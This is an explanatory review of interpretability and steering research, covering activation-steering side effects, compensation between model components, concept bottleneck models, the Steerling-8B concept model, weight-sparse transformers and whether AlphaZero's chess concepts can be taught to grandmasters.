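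Strong pushes often made Qwen3-8B incoherent when researchers pushed its neurons one at a time to generate the replies in the *Neuron Persona Library*. They began with a push 1.25 times as long as a typical activation. If the reply was incoherent, they tried again at 1.0, 0.75 and finally 0.5 times. They generated almost 1.9 million replies, an average of 2.1 for each combination of neuron and direction.

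About 4% of the final replies were off topic, and about as many claimed an identity other than an AI. When the researchers reran 580 of the clearest identity claims, 536 gave the same result, so most of these effects are real. But they don't show that each neuron normally represents the identity it produced, because a push as long as the activation itself is a very large change, and random directions of the same length might also produce odd identities.

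### Strength and side effects

For every steering method in "AxBench", steering more strongly made the model worse at answering the request. Stronger steering in later layers made the concept steadily more prominent, but in earlier layers the concept faded again beyond a certain strength.

Some features barely respond at any strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that, in a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 failed to respond even to the strongest push. These figures exclude features with almost no effect on the output. Steering can require a larger push in late layers, and the model has fewer layers left in which to act on it, even though late layers seem a natural place to steer because they contain many of the features that promote particular words.

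In 2024, Anthropic's researchers steered features related to social bias and reported side effects. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's summary of the study, steering worked within a "sweet spot" of strengths, and the model's abilities declined outside that range. Steering also affected things the researchers hadn't targeted, and a feature's effect didn't always match the texts that activated it.

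The usual checks, which look for very short replies or one word repeated many times in a row, can miss this kind of damage. They flagged none of the 96 replies from the philosophical Qwen model at +500. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also checked for repeated five-word phrases and a shrunken vocabulary, only 12 of the 96 passed, compared with 89 without steering. Earlier studies that relied on the simpler checks may have overestimated how strongly people can safely steer a model.

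Turning up a feature can also leave text fluent but wrong for the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same team turned up a feature related to science and the abilities of AI. Between 50% and 80% of replies about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres then used science and AI vocabulary, though most of the text was otherwise normal. The feature's label was reasonable, and the increase was small enough to keep the text grammatical, but it applied to every request, including those where the concept didn't belong. More named features wouldn't fix this, but a rule for when to turn the feature up might.

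### When the model makes up for the change

Turning off a correctly labelled feature can seem to have no effect because other parts of the model compensate. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and others at Google DeepMind named this the Hydra effect. When they disabled one attention layer in a language model, a later layer made up for part of the loss. They also found late feed-forward layers that reduced the probability of the most likely next word, which could weaken the effect of turning a feature up.

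Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is at least 3. One feature normally supplies 4, and a component in a later layer adds back three quarters of any shortfall below 4. If an operator sets the feature to zero, the later component adds 3 and the model still refuses. The operator might wrongly conclude that the feature plays no part in refusal.

The operator could find the mistake by freezing the later component. With the feature set to zero and the component held at its normal output, also zero, the score is 0 and the model complies. The scores with and without freezing differ by 3 points, which is how much the component compensated. If the feature had no effect even with the later layers frozen, the cause would be something else, such as a wrong label.

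When one feature is turned down, others at the same layer may also make up for it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen3-1.7B related to philosophy, wonder and denying feelings. Turning down any one of them by 500 left recipes and tyre instructions intact. When they turned down all three, some replies were laid out like recipes but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients and steps.

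Pushing three features at once changes the activations more than pushing one, so the size of the change alone could have produced the codes. To check, the researchers pushed in random directions far enough to distort the activations by the same amount. The codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 replies, compared with 7 of 72 for the three features. They also tried five other groups of three features, and none of the 360 replies contained the codes, although these groups caused more looping and broken text than the original three. Testing features one at a time can therefore miss a role they share, but pushing the original three together produced the codes in only about a tenth of the replies.

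Facts seem to have similar backups. Shone and Dunlap found that a model recalls a fact through several readable paths, so changing one neuron rarely makes it answer wrongly. They also examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

When other features can compensate for one that is turned down, an operator who wants to suppress a behaviour has to find all of the backups rather than turn the first feature down further. Knowing 90% of the features involved may achieve very little if the remaining 10% can take over. Turning a behaviour up should be easier, because one working path may be enough.

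### When the model has the information but still makes the mistake

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model's errors in medical triage, where it has to recognise patients who need urgent help. Physicians had judged 144 of their 400 test cases hazardous, and Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of those. But a linear probe on the model's activations, when given one hazardous and one harmless case, ranked the hazardous one higher 98% of the time.

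Basu and colleagues overstate the gap between what the model encodes and what it does when they put it at 53 percentage points. They subtract the share of hazards the model flagged, 45%, from the probe's ranking score, which is a different quantity. Their software also searched the replies for certain keywords and missed some valid warnings. With a better version of the software, the model's share rose to 73%.

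The probe may also have had an easy task. Of the 200 cases written by a physician, 132 were hazardous, compared with only 12 of the other 200, which were real messages from patients. A classifier that could only tell physician-written cases from real ones would get a ranking score of about 0.83. The probe scored higher, so it was probably picking up some medical information, but "near-perfect" knowledge of hazards is too strong a description.

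The attempts at correction gave mixed results:

- **SAE features.** The team set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in the cases the model had caught, and then to twice that level. Neither changed a single verdict.
- **A direction from caught and missed cases.** They subtracted the average activation in missed cases from the average in caught ones, and added the difference. At a strength of 1, this fixed 5 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled 5 of 65 correct detections. At a strength of 10, it fixed 19 and spoiled 4.
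- **Named concepts.** In Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through concepts with names, changing the hazard concepts fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards and spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts did about as well.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change to the SAE features, but they didn't test this by freezing those layers. A poorly trained SAE is at least as likely an explanation. They trained it on about 63,000 tokens, whereas OpenAI used 40 billion for GPT-4. About 1,455 of the Basu SAE's features were active on each token, so resetting 20 of them to ordinary levels may hardly have changed the activation. Changing random features had no effect either, as would be expected if the interventions were too weak. Strengthening the intervention until the text visibly changed would have helped to separate the two explanations.

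Strength mattered for the second method. At a strength of 1, a random direction did just as well, fixing 7 cases and spoiling 7. At a strength of 5, the random direction did more harm than good, while the chosen one fixed 10 more cases than it spoiled. The best result came at 10, the highest strength they tried, so a stronger push might have fixed more. However, they calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on, and their comparison doesn't count new false alarms among harmless cases, so a push that made the model call everything urgent would look like a success.

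Even at that strength, steering left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. The difference between caught and missed cases may not lie along a single direction, or it may vary from one kind of emergency to another. Training a separate direction for each kind and testing it on new cases would show which. Basu and colleagues also propose using the probe without steering, to flag cases for a person to review.

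## Models built from named concepts

Golden Gate Claude and most of the other steering experiments changed models that nobody had trained to use human concepts. Developers can instead train a model that must compute its answers from a list of concepts chosen in advance. They then decide how much of the computation those concepts cover, and comparing the model with an ordinary one shows what they give up for that coverage.

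### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built image classifiers from two networks. A concept predictor g turns an image x into a score for each named concept, and an answer predictor f receives nothing but those scores:

ĉ = g(x), answer = f(ĉ)

One task was to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to, using 11,788 photographs. The concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as having a black wing or a certain bill shape. Suppose the photograph shows a yellow-billed cuckoo, which looks much like a black-billed one. If the concept predictor gets the bill colour wrong, the answer predictor will probably name the wrong cuckoo. Someone who knows nothing about cuckoos can still see that the bill is yellow, correct that attribute and have the model recalculate the answer.

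Koh and colleagues trained the two networks in several ways. The answer predictor learned from the true attributes in the independent version and from the concept predictor's output in the sequential version. In the joint version, both networks trained together to reduce errors on species and attributes. Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert's corrections by replacing groups of predicted attributes with the true ones.

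| Model | Wrong species | Wrong attributes | Effect of correcting attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 17.5% | 9.3%, read with a linear probe | Not tested |
| Predicts species and attributes separately | 16.2% | Not given | None, by design |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% | No improvement |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% | Some improvement |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% | Largest improvement |

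The most accurate bottleneck was the one that gained nothing from corrections. Its answer predictor used raw scores with no fixed scale, so the researchers had to guess which number meant "yes". When they gave it probabilities instead, corrections helped, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

Even in the independent version, accuracy did not rise much until several groups of attributes were corrected. A real expert's corrections would probably improve accuracy less, because the simulation used error-free corrections and assumed that all birds of a species look alike.

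A bottleneck doesn't always reduce accuracy. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten signs such as bone spurs, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary one. Radiologists use these signs to assign the grade, so the list contained most of what the task required. Correcting the model's predictions for two of the signs cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade.

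### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure whether a list of concepts is enough. A list is complete if the concept scores alone can reproduce the model's predictions:

completeness = (best accuracy using only the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (model's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

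A score of 1 means the concepts recover all of the model's accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than guessing. With 200 species, guessing is right 0.5% of the time. The independent bottleneck's score would be (76.0 − 0.5) / (82.5 − 0.5), or 0.92, and the joint bottleneck's would be 0.97. The formula applies only roughly here, because Koh and colleagues trained separate networks instead of reading concepts from the ordinary classifier.

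Both versions used the same 112 attribute names, but joint training could adjust the attribute scores in whatever way helped to identify the species. Completeness measures how much information those scores carry, which may be more than the names describe. The joint bottleneck's higher completeness therefore doesn't mean that its attributes describe birds better.

### Leakage and side channels

When a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't mention, researchers call this leakage. Suppose a model gives "yellow bill" a probability of 0.8 for one species and 0.9 for another. Both mean "yes", but the answer predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

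leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the uncertainty about the answer y, c is the plain yes or no, and ĉ is the probability. If the two species are equally common, knowing only that the bill is yellow leaves one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the probability as well leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows how much information concept probabilities can carry beyond the concepts themselves. In two artificial datasets, the concepts had nothing to do with the answer, so a model using only the concepts should have been right about half the time. Models that passed on probabilities were still highly accurate. When the researchers rounded the probabilities to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%.

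When a concept carries information that its name doesn't describe, which is called leakage, the name is a poor guide to what changing the concept will do. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps to predict that someone is male. Turning "young" down would also remove the information about the team. The paper notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

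Correcting a model's predicted concepts can also make its answers worse. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with much more weight on predicting the grade than on predicting the signs. When they replaced its predicted signs with the true ones, its error in predicting the grade rose slightly, probably because the answer predictor had learned to use scores that no longer matched their labels.

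Developers can make up for missing concepts more openly by adding a side channel, a path from the input to the answer that bypasses the concepts. But correcting a concept then has less effect on the answer. Suppose a yellow bill normally adds 2 to a species' score. If half of that evidence arrives through the side channel, correcting the bill's colour changes the score by only 1, which may not be enough to change the answer. The extreme case is the bird classifier that predicted species and attributes separately, where changing the attributes had no effect on the answers. It also had the lowest error of all, 16.2%.

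A side channel can make leakage look low. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored models by how much more their predicted concepts revealed about the answer than the true concepts did. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, while ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored lower because it predicts the answer from the image, so it has little need to encode extra information in the concepts.

### Steerling-8B

A language model can write about almost anything, so it needs a much longer list of named concepts. Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, has 33,732. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. To make the list, Guide Labs had language models tag millions of documents, merged similar tags, and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

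The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes a concept module between the transformer's last layer and the step that chooses words. The module splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + e

The first part, k, is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum for 101,196 concepts that the model forms during training without labels. The remainder, e, is what k and u leave out. At most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to each token.

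The three parts always add up to the original activation, so this isn't a strict bottleneck. It works like an SAE with the reconstruction error added back, except that the model and its dictionary are trained together. The remainder is a side channel, and training randomly drops some of it to reduce the model's dependence on it.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that passed only the concepts to the final step. A later test shows why Guide Labs kept the remainder. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test with four choices per question, a small model trained without the remainder got about 31% right, compared with 36% for one trained with it. Guessing gets 25%, so the concepts, named and unlabelled together, recovered about 6 of the 11 points above chance, a completeness of roughly 0.55. This estimate is rough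 because both models were close to guessing.

By contrast, Guide Labs' announcement of *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results could be right if the remainder helps the model learn but matters less after training.

### How much passes through the concepts

Guide Labs measures coverage by what each part adds to the score of the predicted token. If those amounts are K, U and E, then

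concept share = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|)

The company reports an average of 87.6% for the final model, which leaves 12.4% for the remainder. The 87.6% includes both named and unlabelled concepts, so the named ones account for less. People can name some of the unlabelled concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists examples such as British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode characters.

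The remainder can have a large influence even when the concept share is high. Suppose the named concepts add 6 to a word's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 5, and the remainder adds 1. The concept share is 11/12 by absolute size, or 92%, but removing the remainder would halve the total from 2 to 1.

The names are reasonably good. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted the words most associated with the concept in the training text. The automatically written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other people had written averaged 3.50. A language model rated a sample of names 3.77 for how well they matched the words that the concepts promote in Steerling-8B.

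This match depends on how the model is trained. For part of training, Guide Labs replaced the model's own concept strengths with the labelled ones, to stop it from using the named concepts to carry other information. In small models, phasing this out early in training lowered the rating from about 3.7 to 2.6 but didn't affect ability. A language model can apparently perform just as well when its named concepts carry information unrelated to their names, so benchmark scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

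### The cost in ability

Ismail and colleagues describe interpretability as a fixed tax, meaning a small overhead that doesn't grow with the model. To test this, Guide Labs trained language models of various sizes on the same data, with and without the concept module. The module only slightly shifted the curves relating compute to prediction loss. Its share of the parameters also falls as models get larger, from about 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling-8B.

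The largest training runs in this comparison used about 1/250 as much compute as Steerling-8B. Measuring how much the named-concept design hurts performance at full size would require training an ordinary model of the same size on the same data. Other companies' models can't serve as that baseline because their data and compute differ. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Guide Labs says those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

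The company also says that interpretability improves with scale. The concept share rose with compute in the small models, but Steerling-8B reached only 87.6%, below the 91.9% that the trend predicted. The remainder was therefore about 50% larger than predicted.

### What the dials do

Guide Labs strengthens a concept by adding its direction to the activations at every layer from a chosen one onwards. The direction is one of the model's own parameters, so nobody has to estimate it from examples. The company tested 72 concepts using scoring based on "AxBench". It rated replies only for the concept and the quality of the writing, each out of 2, and the overall score is again a harmonic mean.

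| Stage of training | Method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After main training | None | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training | Prompt describing the concept | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training | Concept turned up | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training | Concept turned up | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The dials produced the concepts more strongly than prompts did, but the writing was worse, so the best overall scores were about equal. In an earlier test of 100 concepts, steering also lowered quality, from 1.63 to 1.37 (Nguyen, 2026, *Steering Interpretable Language Models*).

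Steering with Steerling-8B's concepts matched prompting, a much better result than in "AxBench", where SAE features scored less than a fifth as much as prompting. But the two tests used different models and scoring, and prompting was probably less effective on Steerling-8B because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

After the main training, about a third of the model's named concepts never became active, however hard the researchers pushed them. Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered such pushes. It therefore added four short training phases in which it pushed concepts and rewarded the model for responding, which improved both scores. Some of the control therefore comes from this extra training, not from the named concepts alone.

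Turning concepts down can also have side effects. When the researchers subtracted a concept for publishing, words such as "ISBN" became less likely, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because they point in the opposite direction from the concept. The company now lowers only the scores of words that the concept promotes. It can do this because the concepts feed directly into the choice of words, so the researchers can calculate which words a change will affect.

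Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the share of harmful replies to a set of dangerous prompts fell from 80% to 29% when researchers both suppressed the concepts behind those replies and copied in the concept strengths from the sentence "I cannot help with that". But copying in a refusal could stop almost any reply, and the figure doesn't measure how often the model would also refuse harmless requests.

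### An outside test

In a medical triage experiment, Basu and colleagues found that changing Steerling-8B's hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. This is weaker evidence against controlling the model through its named concepts than it seems, because the model could barely tell hazardous cases from harmless ones even before any steering. It flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones.

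Much of the apparent steering may have been chance. The model had caught 36% of the hazards in the physician-written cases, and its original answers involved random sampling. Answering again with the same 36% chance of a warning would have fixed about 36% of its misses and lost 64% of its correct detections. Suppressing random concepts gave similar results, fixing 31% and losing 62%.

The concepts may not have suited the task either. Basu and colleagues describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but Guide Labs classifies only about 8% of them under medicine. Named concepts didn't turn a weak model into a useful triage tool in this experiment, which didn't test whether they would correct a model that already does the task fairly well.

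### Models with few connections

Steerling-8B's named concepts appear only after the last layer of the transformer, and Guide Labs doesn't claim that people can understand the layers before it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI's researchers tried to make the layers of a transformer easier to read. They trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. Nobody chooses these models' concepts in advance, but they have far fewer connections to trace.

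The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of a set of simple tasks. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the rest of the network couldn't easily compensate. This would help an operator who wants to switch a behaviour off.

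The comparison is between models with the same prediction loss, not the same size. At a given size, making the weights sparser makes the model less capable. Larger sparse models had a better trade-off between capability and circuit readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than commercial models have.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial share of a sparse model's nonzero weights individually, far more than in an ordinary model. But the study used small models, including OpenAI's original model for code, so it doesn't show that the approach works at a larger scale.

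Sparse models might still help people control ordinary ones. OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that convert activations from one to the other. A combination of layers from both models still predicted text well. In principle, an operator could work out a change in the sparse model and use a bridge to apply it to the dense one, although any mismatch between the two would make the result less predictable.

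## Concepts that people do not have

Developers who build a model from named concepts can only use concepts that people already have. A model that outperforms people may rely on concepts that people do not have, and no list written in advance would include them.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, expected alien concepts to become a problem only once models passed human ability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) sets out this forecast, and Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate. Olah drew the forecast as a curve of how readable models are as they become more capable. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat larger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. More capable models can represent the real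 concepts, so they become easier to read again, up to about human level. Beyond that level, Olah expected concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

The evidence for the rise was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image model. Nothing comparable supported the fall. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would sit on the curve, Olah speculated that it had abstractions Go players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected abstractions on the falling part of the curve to be extremely useful to anyone who masters them, but to take more and more work to learn. He had already met a mild version of this in ordinary image models, where he learned more about telling dog breeds apart than he needed to know.

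Hubinger thought the predicted fall in readability might depend on the assumption that people read the model without help. With AI systems assisting them, readability might keep rising or level off. Daniel Filan argued in a later review of the post that a model could have simple concepts that nobody manages to extract. Human ideas are easy for humans to understand, but neuroscientists still can't recover them from the brain's wiring. Filan also pointed out that Go players had learned a lot from the moves of strong open-source programs, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside one.

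### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect the fall in interpretability to come late, or not at all. It holds that, because of how the world is structured, any capable learner should find certain summaries useful, whether it is a person or a machine. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its effect on the rest of the room takes little more than its temperature and pressure, because the other details average out. The main objection is that a summary is useful only for some purpose. A system with different goals, or one that can track more detail, may need summaries that people have never needed.

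*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes a related proposal. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways, and suggests that both are heading towards a shared statistical model of reality. One of its tests uses pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers find the k pictures with the nearest activations in a vision model and the k captions nearest to its caption in a language model, then count how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists. With 1,001 pairs and ten neighbours each, unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance.

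The level of chance agreement is much less obvious for other similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that scores based on all the distances at once tend to rise with the number of dimensions in the activations, even when the two models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 chances of a high score, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. Bigger models could therefore get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

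To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the best score many times. This gives a threshold c that unrelated data would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

corrected score = (observed score − c) / (highest possible score − c)

or zero if the observed score is below c. If the observed score is 0.40, the threshold is 0.35 and the maximum is 1, only 0.08 remains. After this correction, the convergence in overall distances largely disappeared. The overlap between neighbours survived, although the models didn't agree on how far away those neighbours were.

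The correction may have removed a real trend. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85) in one family of language models. They could predict this drop from properties of the individual models, without comparing the models with each other. When they compared fixed layers instead of taking the best match, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question.

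They also examined a finding that neighbour overlap collapses when researchers use more items. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,000 items but the nearest 0.01% of 100,000, so the larger test measures much finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed nearly stable. Models thus seem to share broad groupings more than fine ones.

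Two models could share a concept that no person has, so even strong agreement between models wouldn't show that people can read them. These models also learned from photographs people took and text people wrote, so some agreement with human categories is unsurprising. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their similarity was mostly in the layers that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning fails. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats convergence as well established but says there is no consensus on what models are converging towards.

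Shared neighbours are also not enough to transfer a dial from one model to another. If one model stretches some distances and shrinks others without changing their order, every item keeps the same neighbours, but a push of the same length and direction could have a very different effect.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess allows a cleaner test. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. Any human concepts the network contains must have developed without examples from human games.

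In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for human chess concepts at every layer of the network and at many points in training. They wrote code for 116 concepts, such as having both bishops, and added the components of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions.

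Probes detected many of the concepts in AlphaZero. Most did poorly until about 32,000 training steps out of a million, then improved quickly. AlphaZero's piece values also approached those taught to beginners, such as about nine pawns for a queen. This supports the idea that some concepts are natural for any strong chess player, human or machine.

AlphaZero's preferences can differ between training runs, however. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs that began from different random numbers. In a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez, two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two strongly preferred another reply. Human experts consider the two replies equally good. Chance in training can evidently determine which option AlphaZero prefers when the game doesn't favour one.

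The probes also left a lot unexplained. For many concepts, accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 main blocks, and sometimes fell after that. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks may be choosing a move or computing features that weren't among the concepts tested. When they split the activations into recurring patterns without labels, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in later layers.

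Some results resemble Olah's curve on a small scale. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's score for threats first became easier to predict from the network's activations and then harder. Its score for material (the pieces each side has) also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. But the probes only tested how well the activations predicted scores from Stockfish's formulas. AlphaZero may have developed a better idea of a threat, which a good player might recognise immediately.

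One group of errors did have an explanation that any chess player would understand. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. This is probably because AlphaZero's network has to look a little way ahead during an exchange of pieces, whereas Stockfish leaves this to its search.

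Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), make a stronger claim about a different model, an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They describe its deeper layers as increasingly alien. When they probed the model for six concepts, including control of the centre, accuracy was as high as 80% to 85% in the early layers but typically 50% to 65% by layer 15.

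Their results don't establish that. A concept can fade from the late layers because the model has finished using it, one explanation McGrath and colleagues gave for AlphaZero. Lomasov and colleagues also compared layers within one model, whereas Olah's curve compares models of different ability.

They then tried Chess960, in which the pieces start in a random arrangement, and accuracy was 1 to 12 percentage points lower. They take this as a sign that the model had memorised patterns instead of learning concepts. But they had trained these probes only on ordinary chess, so the probes, rather than the model, may have failed to generalise.

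### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

If human concepts fail to explain a layer, we still don't know what the layer contains. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of the missing concepts and teach them to people.

The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that scored the selected line higher than the rejected ones at every step, using as few of the activation's numbers as possible.

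Suppose an activation has two numbers. Over two moves, the preferred line produces (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the rejected line produces (1, 1) and (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) gives the preferred line scores of 2 and 3, and the rejected line a score of 1 both times. The method leaves out the second number because it isn't needed. Other positions where this direction separates good lines from bad ones then serve as examples of the concept.

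This procedure produces many directions, including familiar ideas and accidents of a single position. Schut and colleagues used two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. A useful concept should improve its play more than training on random positions does. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
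- **Novelty.** They checked whether the direction was easier to rebuild from the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games than from its activations on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

The novelty filter compares how AlphaZero's network represents positions from its own games and from human games, so it doesn't directly test what people know. A grandmaster could understand an idea that rarely appears in grandmasters' games, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues also found that, in one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and human games along 7,857. They treat this as evidence of superhuman knowledge, but a count of directions can't show whether the extra ones are meaningful.

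Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles went together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
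|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the study is too small to show how much they learned. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If the ten scores that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the evidence is weaker than reported.

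The study also had no comparison group. The later puzzles could have been easier, though the researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random. The grandmasters might also have learned something more general, such as to look for a quiet move when an attack seems obvious. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. A group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to show whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts or something more general. The researchers included such a comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and examples of the concept worked much better than random positions.

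The concepts were unusual but understandable. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, that weakness made it worthwhile to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece are both standard ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. In another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster described a move as useful but called the follow-up plan "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the concept and two of four afterwards.

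Nobody could say exactly what the examples had in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, often by improving the position of one's own pieces, but warn that this description may be incomplete. An operator who waited for a precise name before using such a concept might wait indefinitely, but examples were apparently enough for a person to begin applying it.

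The study can't show what share of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts people could learn. The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn from a few examples, then taught them to grandmasters who were among the best players in the world. The grandmasters never saw the concepts that the program failed to learn this way, even if a stronger learner could have grasped them.

### New words, proteins and proofs

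Schut and colleagues measured novelty numerically partly because any description in ordinary language makes a new idea sound like existing ones. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. In 2025, John Hewitt and others proposed inventing words for ideas that only people or only models have.

Researchers can give a model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. They continue training until prompts containing the word produce the intended behaviour, such as shorter answers. An operator can then control that behaviour by using the word in a prompt. The training teaches the model what the word means, but the operator still has to learn from examples what it does. The word could also have effects that nobody tested.

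In biology, people can sometimes look for a feature's meaning outside the model. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou fitted SAEs to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. Many features matched entries in biological databases, such as binding sites, while others seemed coherent but matched no entry. An unmatched feature might mark a structure that biologists haven't described, or it might reflect a quirk of the training data. A laboratory could investigate by altering the part of the protein where the feature fires and measuring whether the protein still folds or binds normally. If the alterations had a consistent effect, biologists could begin to define the feature.

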